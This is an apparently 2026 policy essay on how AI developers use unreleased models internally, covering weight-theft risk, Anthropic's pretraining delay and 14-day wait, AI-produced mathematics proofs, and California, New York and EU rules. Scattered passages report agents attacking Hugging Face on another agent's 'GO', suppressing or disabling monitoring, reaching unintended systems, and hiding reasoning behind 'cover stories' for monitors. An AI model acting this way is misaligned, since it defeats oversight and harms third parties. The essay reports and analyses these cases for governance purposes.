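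Keeping the group small slows both engineering and learning about the model. Assuming 1,000 responses a day for each engineer, as before, a group of eight would need about four days for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses, and about six months for one that occurs once in 500,000. A company that doesn't want to wait that long must eventually enlarge the group, and it can use the first weeks to decide which controls must be ready by then.

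Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Lotz reports that the delay was at least six weeks and was mainly meant to allow time to secure the model weights and improve alignment. Amodei said Anthropic was acting in advance, not responding to an incident or a credible concern about one. He was prepared to postpone the run again if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

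This is the only one of the four that works before the new weights exist, and it follows METR's 2025 advice to improve security before building more powerful models. Anthropic had a lot to improve, since the security reviews described earlier placed it at or below SL3.

How Anthropic uses the six weeks matters more than the wait itself. If 50 people have access to the weights, and the yearly chance of a breach through each is the assumed 0.1%, the breach risk over six weeks is about 0.6%. If the company used the time to halve each person's chance, the risk over the model's first year would fall from 4.9% to 2.5%, and it would stay lower in later years. If the company only waited, it would face almost the same risk six weeks later.

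Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up nearly half of the lead. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Some safety research needs deeper access than ordinary engineering does, so Anthropic will have to ensure that the move does not increase the number of people who can read the weights.

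Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a much lower estimate of what the delay achieves. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Using its model, the group estimates that postponing the run delays dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues in the meantime, so the company can start the later run with better methods. Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things, since a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. Neither measures whether the weights will be safer in January.

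Anthropic will also test a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that "advances the frontier". During that period, staff may not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones.

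The wait does very little to prevent theft of the model's weights, and was not designed to. The weights are already in storage when it begins, and the people who could copy them on the first day can still copy them on the fourteenth. The wait restricts only one use of the model, so staff can keep using it for other work, with the accounts and servers this requires. The number of agents may fall somewhat while researchers working on new capabilities wait.

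It does give the company more time to think. The February review took one day, and a finished model could now spend two weeks with testers and embedded evaluators before it starts work on its successor. The earlier proposal by annawang was stricter in one way, since it would bar every use except safety testing for at least ten days. That would keep most employees and agents away from the new model, and so do more to reduce the ways someone could steal it.

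Anthropic will also have to decide which models and tasks its controls cover. Model 2 was only somewhat better than Mythos 5, so it is debatable whether it advanced the frontier, but staff were soon using it heavily. Amodei points out that Anthropic has used AI for years on routine tasks such as filtering data and making calculations on its chips more efficient. At the other extreme, he imagines models that build their successors without human involvement or understanding. Much of what an engineer asks an agent to do falls between the two, such as fixing a bug in the software that trains the agent's successor.

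### The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait of every frontier company. In the passage Lifland quotes, he proposes "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could extend substantially. The requirement would apply to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, and a company could not use such a model to improve future models during the wait.

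The effect depends on how often new models appear. If a company finishes a frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait keeps the newest one out of capability research about 15% of the time, and a 60-day wait keeps it out about two thirds of the time. With a 90-day wait, researchers would nearly always be working with the previous model.

Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, the project also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers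 every small improvement to a model. Lifland still thinks the 14-day experiment is worthwhile, partly because it lets a company practise.

The two men also disagree about how a government should control the pace. Johnson describes Amodei as open to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, but keener on blocking the training or deployment of models that lack matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for building safer technology. Lifland favours the limit on computing power. This would also have some bearing on theft, because agents need computing power to run and a tight limit could mean fewer of them working on the company's systems.

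Lifland's larger objection is that all of this is still far too fast. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. In the essay, Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

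Mowshowitz (2026) disputes the last of those reasons in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In his reading, Amodei has to believe that well-run operations and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, because otherwise Anthropic could not justify its strategy of staying among the leaders and setting an example of good practice for others to copy. Mowshowitz replies that a leading company also pushes its rivals to go faster, and he calls the standard it sets "woefully inadequate".

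He concedes that, for today's systems, safeguards solve most of the problems in practice. Anthropic's experience that year mostly supports this, since better operations would have kept the contractors out of Mythos Preview and the biology filters on. But a record of fixable mistakes is not much evidence about a future model that can look for such mistakes itself, and in that summer's tests, models had already entered systems that nobody meant them to reach.

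During a legal wait of two or three months, companies could not put their newest model to its most valuable internal use, so they would lose less by keeping it on a closed network, where testers and safety researchers could work with it. A 14-day wait hardly offers this opportunity. Amodei's proposal, as worded, restricts only what the model may be used for. If lawmakers also want to make theft harder, they would have to add a rule about where the weights stay during the wait and who may access them.

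## What developers gain from using unreleased models

A company that restricts or delays its staff's use of a new model loses some of the work the model could have done. The best evidence of how much comes from mathematics and AI research, two uses that need very different access to the model. In 2026 unreleased models solved several famous mathematical problems, and Anthropic published figures on how much of its own work Claude does.

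### Mathematics with few people

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, is that all the important zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) lie on a single line. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

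Mills reported that Alpöge worked with an unreleased research version of Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's letter explaining who did what. Alpöge had been combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guided the pair to a similar setting for the real problem. From there, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The letter's timeline covers about six weeks, from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16.

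Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power this took, and argues that it was far more than an individual could buy. That is plausible, but the post gives no figure to support it.

Anthropic was more open about an attempt on the same problem in August. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Anthropic says that the model tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, each working on part of the task. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous bound of 41.6%. Two Anthropic mathematicians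 checked the work, and another employee helped Claude write the proof in Lean. Two outside experts also examined the paper, and they did not need the model to do so.

The main results of 2026 differed enormously in how many agents and how much computing they needed, where the companies have released figures.

| Result | People | Agents | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| August: more zeros on the line (Anthropic) | One employee giving instructions, three checking or formalising | About 60 | 31 million output tokens |
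| September: Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | Unknown | About 10,000 at once | About 130 billion output tokens |
| October: hundreds of open problems (OpenAI) | Unknown | Mostly one per problem | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
| November: Riemann hypothesis (Anthropic) | One mathematician | Unknown | Undisclosed |
| December: exotic spheres (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company started training the model on August 28 and launched the agents on September 1, before training had finished. It later moved them to a newer snapshot. The agents had a solution after about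 88 hours, and OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

A month later the same model solved problems much more cheaply. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model, 63% of them full solutions, and estimated very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing for each. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost was between $400,000 and $4 million.

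In December an unnamed internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres. A continuous map can match these to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, but no map that is smooth in both directions can. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes that one such sphere exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture, and that the accompanying papers extend the result to infinitely many.

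The lead paper follows a programme that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped develop. By the next day, Morrison had published a plan for checking the lead paper's argument in Lean and invited others to join in, as described in Morrison's *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026). None of them needed access to OpenAI's model for this, because the papers were public.

### Whether the mathematics needed wide access

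The results depended on computing power and, for the Riemann hypothesis, on one expert's judgment. Nothing in these cases suggests that they required company-wide access to the model, and a dozen people with accounts could probably have run all five projects.

Sumner's part in the August result is some evidence for wider access, because a company that reserved its research model for mathematicians would have excluded the person who gave it the problem. But Sumner left the mathematics to Claude and mostly sent it encouragement. OpenAI's October release also shows that a company can work through a list of thousands of problems without waiting for an employee to try one.

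OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on Navier–Stokes, but says that it monitored and isolated them throughout. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Sumner's subagents instead downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already made their discovery, which they could have done on a closed network with a stored copy of the mathematical literature.

Isolation hinders mathematicians little because the answer is much smaller than the work behind it. The Navier–Stokes agents produced about 410,000 tokens, or 1.6 megabytes of text, a second. That is about 500 times RAND's proposed limit on outgoing data for a two-terabyte model, but almost none of the text had to leave the system. Even the Riemann proof, at an assumed 50 bytes a line, is about 850 megabytes, less than 1% of what the limit would allow in a year. A computer can also check a Lean proof on arrival, so recipients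 don't have to trust the model that wrote it.

However, publishing such results weakens security. METR had observed that a secret model is partly protected because potential thieves don't know about it, and a published proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows every intelligence service that Anthropic has something worth stealing.

Outside mathematicians also have reason to worry when a company keeps its best model for its own staff. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes. The rumours turned out to be about related work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. OpenAI says it saw none of that work before its release, but could not rule out that de-identified data from the two men's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Axios questioned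 whether researchers can safely use the companies' tools for unpublished discoveries. Some of what a developer gains from internal use may therefore be a loss to its customers.

OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was working on releasing the model responsibly. If it succeeds, the main gain from using the model internally in October was time, because outside mathematicians could have tried the same problems later.

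### What Anthropic's figures measure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, drew a different conclusion from the Riemann proof. In comments quoted by Mowshowitz, he warned that its methods should work for anything a computer can definitively test, including improvements to AI itself. Anthropic has published more about using models to improve AI than about any other use.

In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Earlier in the year the company had put the share at 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic also said in the filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Claude's share and the output per engineer both measure how much code the company adds, not how useful it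 is, so an agent that writes a long program where a short one would do raises both.

Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. Deciding whether an agent led a project or only carried out most of the work takes judgment, and a model rating another model's work may overlook the same problems. The rise is more informative than the exact level, provided that Anthropic rated both months the same way.

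Both figures cover all Claude models, released and unreleased. In early February the best model available to most staff was Opus 4.6, which the public could also use. By August staff were relying heavily on Mythos 5, whose weights also serve the public as Fable 5, and on the unreleased Model 2. Some of the increase must have come from models that outsiders could not use, but these figures don't show how much.

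A little direct evidence of the gains from Mythos Preview comes from the weeks when only Anthropic and a few partners and testers had it. In March, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated that the model roughly quadrupled their output, gentic.news reported. Anthropic also gave models difficult moments from real research sessions and compared their choice of next step with the human researcher's. Opus 4.5, a public model, chose better than the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April.

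Those numbers sound dramatic, but the company's research has sped up much less. Anthropic's August risk report said that AI made its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A simple formula shows how this is compatible with 45 times as much code. If writing code takes up a fraction *f* of researchers' time, and AI makes that part *k* times faster, the whole job becomes

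1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

times as fast. Suppose that coding once took half the time and that 45 times as much code means 45 times the speed, which is generous. The research would then be 1.96 times as fast, because people would still do the other half at the old pace.

The same formula roughly estimates what a company loses by keeping its engineers on an older model. If the older model made coding only 20 times as fast, research would be 1.90 times as fast, a loss of less than 3%. A withheld model would be worth much more if it could also do the rest of the job, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, so the next-step experiment may matter more than the share of code.

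The loss from restricting internal use also depends on how good the best public model is. In February, Anthropic's engineers would have had to go back from Mythos Preview to Opus 4.6, which was much weaker. In the summer, those using Model 2 could have gone back to Mythos 5, which was only about a month of normal progress behind, so Anthropic would have lost fairly little by restricting Model 2, though the gap may have been wider for internal work. A large gap also makes a model more valuable to a thief, so the models a company would gain most from using widely are often the ones whose theft would hurt it most.

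### Why automated research spreads access

An engineer who uses one agent and reads everything it writes adds little to what people at the company can already reach. But the engineer spends much of the day waiting for the agent, and can get more done by running several. If 1,000 engineers each run ten agents every day, the company has 10,000 agents working on its own systems, as many as OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes.

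The runs also get longer as models take on bigger tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. An agent may need less time than a person, but Claude's second attempt at the Riemann hypothesis in August took a day and a half. If a run continues overnight, the agent's credentials have to stay valid, and nobody is there to decide whether to grant a permission it lacks. The engineer can keep the agent from stalling by granting it more permissions at the start than it is likely to need.

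An agent needs more permissions for research than for coding. To test an idea about training, it must change the training code, run a job on a cluster and then load the new model to measure it. The last step gives the agent access to a set of weights. These may belong to a small experimental model that isn't worth stealing, but if the company runs small and large experiments on the same cluster, or uses the same credentials for both, the agent may be able to reach the valuable weights too.

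Human review can't keep up with this volume. An engineer who spent ten minutes a day reading new code in 2024 would need seven and a half hours a day to read 45 times as much with the same care. Engineers will instead read less of it, or have a second model review the first one's work. Model review is risky because one agent may wrongly accept another's approval, as when one of the July agents at OpenAI took another's "GO" as permission to attack Hugging Face.

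Each of these changes makes the next one more tempting. Once agents write the code, run the experiments and review the results, the remaining human approvals account for most of the delay, and a company competing with others has an obvious reason to drop them. Agents working on pure mathematics create less of this pressure because a computer can check their finished proofs, whereas a change to the training code may pass every test and still contain a flaw that lets someone copy the model's weights.

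### The model as researcher or as subject

Safety researchers want the strongest model so they can use it to run experiments on other models or study the model itself. The case for giving them access is much stronger when they want to study it.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small models whose weights anyone can download. The failures included deception and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

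A thief would gain nothing by stealing the models the agents worked on, because their weights were already public. This kind of research also doesn't require the company's code or its main training cluster. Training a small open model takes few machines, which could run on a closed network with a stored copy of the literature, much as in the Navier–Stokes project. A company could also use a public model as the researcher, and would lose only the benefit of the withheld model's greater skill.

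The study's success is less informative about failures that nobody has learned to measure. An agent can tell whether a method reduces sycophancy if it has a test for sycophancy, but ordinary use of Mythos Preview revealed some behavior that nobody had a test for beforehand. In addition, a remedy that works on a small model may fail on a much larger one.

In a related argument, Amodei compares trying to solve the alignment risks of 2023's AI to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria, because those models could not deceive anyone to a significant degree or act coherently in the world. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a good reason for safety researchers to work on strong models, but it doesn't by itself justify using a withheld one, because many strong models are public.

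Some research can only be done on the withheld model itself. To learn whether it can break into a well-protected operating system, evaluators have to test it, preferably in its helpful-only version. They might infer a trend from weaker models, but they could miss a sudden improvement like the one Anthropic saw with Mythos Preview. Interpretability researchers also need access to the model, because activations are specific to each model. A pattern linked to deception in a public model may look different in its successor or be absent.

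Mills gives another reason to study the strongest models directly. Her sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. If weaker models don't do this, researchers can't learn from them how to detect it. A company that let no one use such a model would have to build monitors for its next model without having studied the problem. After the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI said it was focusing on understanding the model and would use what it learned to decide how fast to proceed.

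A company can usually tell which kind of safety work it is doing by asking whether it could use a weaker model instead. Weaker agents in the study by Chen and colleagues might have produced worse methods, but any method that worked would still be useful. Testing a weaker model would not show how well the withheld model can hack. Anthropic's planned 14-day wait allows both kinds of work, since it bars only research meant to make later models more capable.

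The two roles also call for different restrictions. Only a few people need deep access to a model under study, while a model doing research may run as thousands of agents, none of which needs access to the model's weights.

The risk is greatest if a company lets a withheld model run experiments on itself. Its agents would then write and run code on systems that hold their own weights, and few people at the company should have that access. The company could avoid this by having a public model run the experiments instead. The public model would be a less capable researcher and could still make mistakes or follow a malicious instruction, but the company would have had months of ordinary use to learn how it tends to fail.

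## Laws and government orders that reach internal use

OpenAI and Anthropic set most of their limits on internal use themselves and could drop them. California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that affects how a developer uses a model it hasn't released. Lawmakers wrote all three mainly for released models, so the laws require much less of a company that uses a model only internally.

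| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, for general-purpose models |
| Covers internal use | Yes | Yes, if the model has a link to New York | Disputed |
| Regular report on internal use | Confidential summary every three months, or on another schedule the developer sets | The same, but the regulator must agree to another schedule | Detailed report only for a model on the market |
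| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Reporting required throughout a model's life |
| Unreleased weights | Developer must publish how it protects them | The same | Adequate cybersecurity, if the Act applies |

### What the two states require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It took effect at the start of 2026, according to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES, 2025).

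Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, and it must then publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. Giving outsiders access mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. By that definition, Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview when partners began using it to search their own software, but not when it gave the model to safety testers. Model 2, which only staff used, would not have required a transparency report.

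Other duties do apply to a model like Model 2. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". Every three months, the developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, through a secure portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

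This law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. The definition covers storing a model as well as using it, so a company can't ignore a dangerous model that it stores but doesn't use. But the quarterly summaries cover only internal use, so they leave out such a model.

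SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so a company could publish a framework that promises only SL2 protection and still comply. But a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into its framework, for example, the state attorney general could sue over a breach. Anthropic could also rewrite the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

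New York's law is very similar. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also creates a register of large developers. Each must file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so it might not cover a model used only by staff in San Francisco on servers outside New York.

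Neither state defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of employees, the amount of work or how much the company depends on the model. Few employees used OpenAI's July research model, but the company launched tens of thousands of agents in its tests, so a definition that counted only people would have missed the risk from those agents.

### A theft that nobody has to report

Both states require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but they define these narrowly. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their exfiltration, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a withheld model, the developer would not have to tell either state under that clause until somebody was hurt, and even then the developer might not know that the stolen copy was responsible.

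The condition was probably a late compromise. A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists amendments that limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. The last change looks unfortunate after the contractors' access to Mythos Preview, since a contractor may be the first to notice such a gap.

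Employees who manage these risks have more protection. The whistleblower part of California's SB 53 also covers theft of model weights that leads to property damage or loss, and the law elsewhere defines property to include intangible property. An employee responsible for that risk may warn the attorney general if they reasonably believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger.

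It is also unclear whether the break-in at Hugging Face would have counted. It caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such deception. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, so that exception might not have applied, but OpenAI could still have argued that the agents' behaviour did not materially raise the risk. If the break-in did count, and the reporting period began on July 20, when OpenAI identified the agents as its own, California's deadline was August 4. New York's rule, had it been in force, would have required a report by July 23.

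California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since turned to public nuisance law, which is older than SB 53. On November 16 he sued OpenAI, calling it a public nuisance and asking a judge to make it change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The suit refers to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That fits SB 53's deception category better than the July attack does. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published investigations and stronger safeguards. If Bonta wins, the state could challenge dangerous internal testing without first showing that an incident met SB 53's definitions.

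### Whether the EU Act covers a model kept off the market

The EU AI Act does not clearly state whether it covers internal deployment. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) treats this as an open question and sets out the arguments on each side. The answer depends largely on the Act's distinction between a model and a system, meaning a model combined with the software and interfaces that let it act.

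There is a fairly strong case that the EU AI Act covers internal systems. The Act applies to a provider that puts a system into service in the Union, including for its "own use". It also applies to organisations in the Union that use a system, and to foreign companies when people in the Union use the system's output. An American developer could therefore come under the Act if its engineers in Dublin used an internal coding agent, or used research that the agent had produced in California. The developer could try to avoid the Act by keeping both the model and its output away from European staff, though nobody yet knows how courts will interpret "in the Union".

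For models, the text gives more support to the argument that internal use is not covered. The Act applies to general-purpose models that a provider places on the market, and its scope clause doesn't mention putting a model into service. Its definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

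A broad reading of "placing on the market" would include use in the provider's own business. In support of this reading, Pistillo cites the European Commission's guidelines, which list using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market, and the definition of commercial activity in an EU deforestation regulation. But this reading would leave almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service, and Pistillo doubts that it fits the natural meaning of the words.

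Pistillo finds another argument from Recital 97 more persuasive. When a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Engineers can do little with a bare model, so most internal deployment would meet this test. Kwon and Casper read the Act the same way, but they rely on an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, so their agreement is not independent support.

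Both sides therefore depend on the same recital, and recitals guide courts but don't create duties. If a court gave weight to the whole recital, the result would depend on what the company did with the model. A company whose agents write most of the code for its products would struggle to argue that this work isn't essential to those products, so the Act would cover the use that exposes a model to the most agents. The argument would be easier to make for a few mathematicians using a withheld model to work on an old conjecture.

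Two further exceptions protect research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this is meant for work such as interpretability research and model organisms, and should not cover automating the development of commercial models. Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a product goes on the market or into service, which Pistillo thinks probably includes tests before internal deployment. These exceptions make sense for science but less sense for preventing theft, because a model that researchers have trained to deceive may be outside the Act even though its theft would be worse than theft of the ordinary version.

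Where the Act does apply, Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply. The Code treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk and calls for assessments throughout a model's life. It also calls for reports of serious cybersecurity breaches even if the model is never released, so it covers theft better than the American state laws do. For internal-only models, though, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see mostly a high-level description of the company's procedures, because the detailed reports are due only when a model goes on the market.

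### What regulators still can't see

Besides unclear scope, Kwon and Casper identify two other gaps in these laws. One is that a model can change quickly inside a company. An internal model has no customers who need a stable version, so staff can retrain it daily. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that the company assesses in January and alters every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, even though no single change was large enough to disclose under the company's own criteria. Quarterly summaries might come too late. The six weeks between Anthropic's internal release of Mythos Preview and its announcement could have fallen entirely between two of them.

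The third gap is that regulators usually have to know a model exists before they can ask about it. They can learn about a released model from complaints, press coverage and outside research, but an internal model produces none of these unless something goes wrong or someone inside speaks up. New York's register will list the companies to ask but not the models they run, and California has no register. Both states receive summaries without the underlying test results, and neither law provides an independent way to check those summaries.

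Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could begin when a company relies on a model for important work, connects it to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. A regulator would need the company to report these conditions honestly. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run the model would be easier to verify, and would cap how much a company could use the model before the rules applied. But it would be a poor measure of exposure to theft. One researcher who loads the weights into a personal program uses very little computing power, but may be a greater danger than OpenAI's isolated Navier–Stokes agents, which used an enormous amount.

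More detailed reports would help with the third gap. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list that covers capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Developers would disclose, among other things:

- how the internal model differs from public ones, and what share of internal computing it uses
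- how long it works without human direction
- what proportion of changes to the training software a human expert reviews
- how the company has tested its safeguards
- roughly how many employees have access, how senior they are and what tiers of access exist

The list also covers public models if a company uses them for sensitive internal work, which is sensible because Mythos 5 and Model 2 did much the same work at Anthropic. The last item is the most useful for judging the risk of theft, but only if the company counts people who can copy the weights separately from people who can query the model. A model with 3,000 users could be well protected or very exposed, depending on how many of them can copy the weights.

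In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari and colleagues propose a new risk report whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model goes into internal use, and offer a common format for all three sets of rules. This would avoid the worst delays of a quarterly schedule, but it would not establish whether the report was accurate. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which an earlier report by Anthropic could not have included.

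### Whether disclosure helps thieves

A document listing a company's best models, who uses them and how it protects them would be valuable to a thief. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of safeguards could help attackers or a misaligned model evade those safeguards. They would limit public reports to summaries and give sensitive material to regulators or trusted outsiders. If the timing of a disclosure would reveal a company's strategy, the company could publish after a short delay. Maheshwari and colleagues likewise intend indicators of insider threats mainly for confidential reports to regulators.

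This answers most of the objection, because the public and a thief need different facts. Intelligence services will assume that Anthropic has a strong unreleased model, and Anthropic's August report confirmed it. If the company also disclosed that 40 people could copy the weights, readers could compare that number with RAND's limit of 20, and a spy would not learn who the 40 were. The names, the locations of the copies and any gaps in the monitoring would help a thief directly, and few members of the public could use them.

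California and New York let companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. California lawmakers first planned to make assessments of internal use public, but later substituted the confidential summaries.

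Confidential reporting carries a risk because the agency collects information about the weaknesses of every large developer, and an attacker might find the agency easier to break into than the companies. California tells Cal OES to restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. New York's office may pass the summaries to other government bodies, which creates more copies. New York's exemption from public-records requests also appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. The matching reference is correct in California's law, which New York followed closely. New York should fix the error before companies start to file.

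Regulators could reduce the danger by keeping only short summaries in their own files and reading sensitive details, such as a map of the company's security, on the company's premises.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. CalMatters (2025) notes that even the legislators who receive California's incident reports may get versions with alleged trade secrets removed. A regulator who reads only a summary depends on what the company believes about itself. Even an honest summary would have omitted the gap in Anthropic's biology filters until the company found it.

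### The export-control order of June 2026

The US government can act much faster than these reporting laws do. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw them. Anthropic restored both on July 1. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described the government's wider approach as licensing in practice.

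The withdrawal cut off customers. It is less clear whether the order restricted Anthropic's own staff, because a company can stop selling a model and keep running it internally. Anthropic later reported heavy internal use of Mythos 5, but that does not show who could use it between June 12 and July 1.

Under US export rules, revealing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, with exceptions for groups such as permanent residents. If the government treats a model's weights as controlled technology, letting an engineer on a work visa read them may require a licence.

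Anthropic could not safely assume that an order like the one covering Fable 5 would exempt foreign staff who only query the model. Those staff have a better argument for exemption, since the model's answers don't reveal its weights. But Fable 5's customers also had only query access, and the order still made Anthropic withdraw it.

An order that excluded foreign nationals would lower the chance of a breach by reducing the number of people with access, but it would be a crude way to do so. A company that wanted to reduce the risk of theft would first remove access from people who don't need the weights, whatever their nationality. The order could also stop safety research if the few people who understood a model's internals were foreign nationals.

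### Evaluators and weights in the bills before Congress

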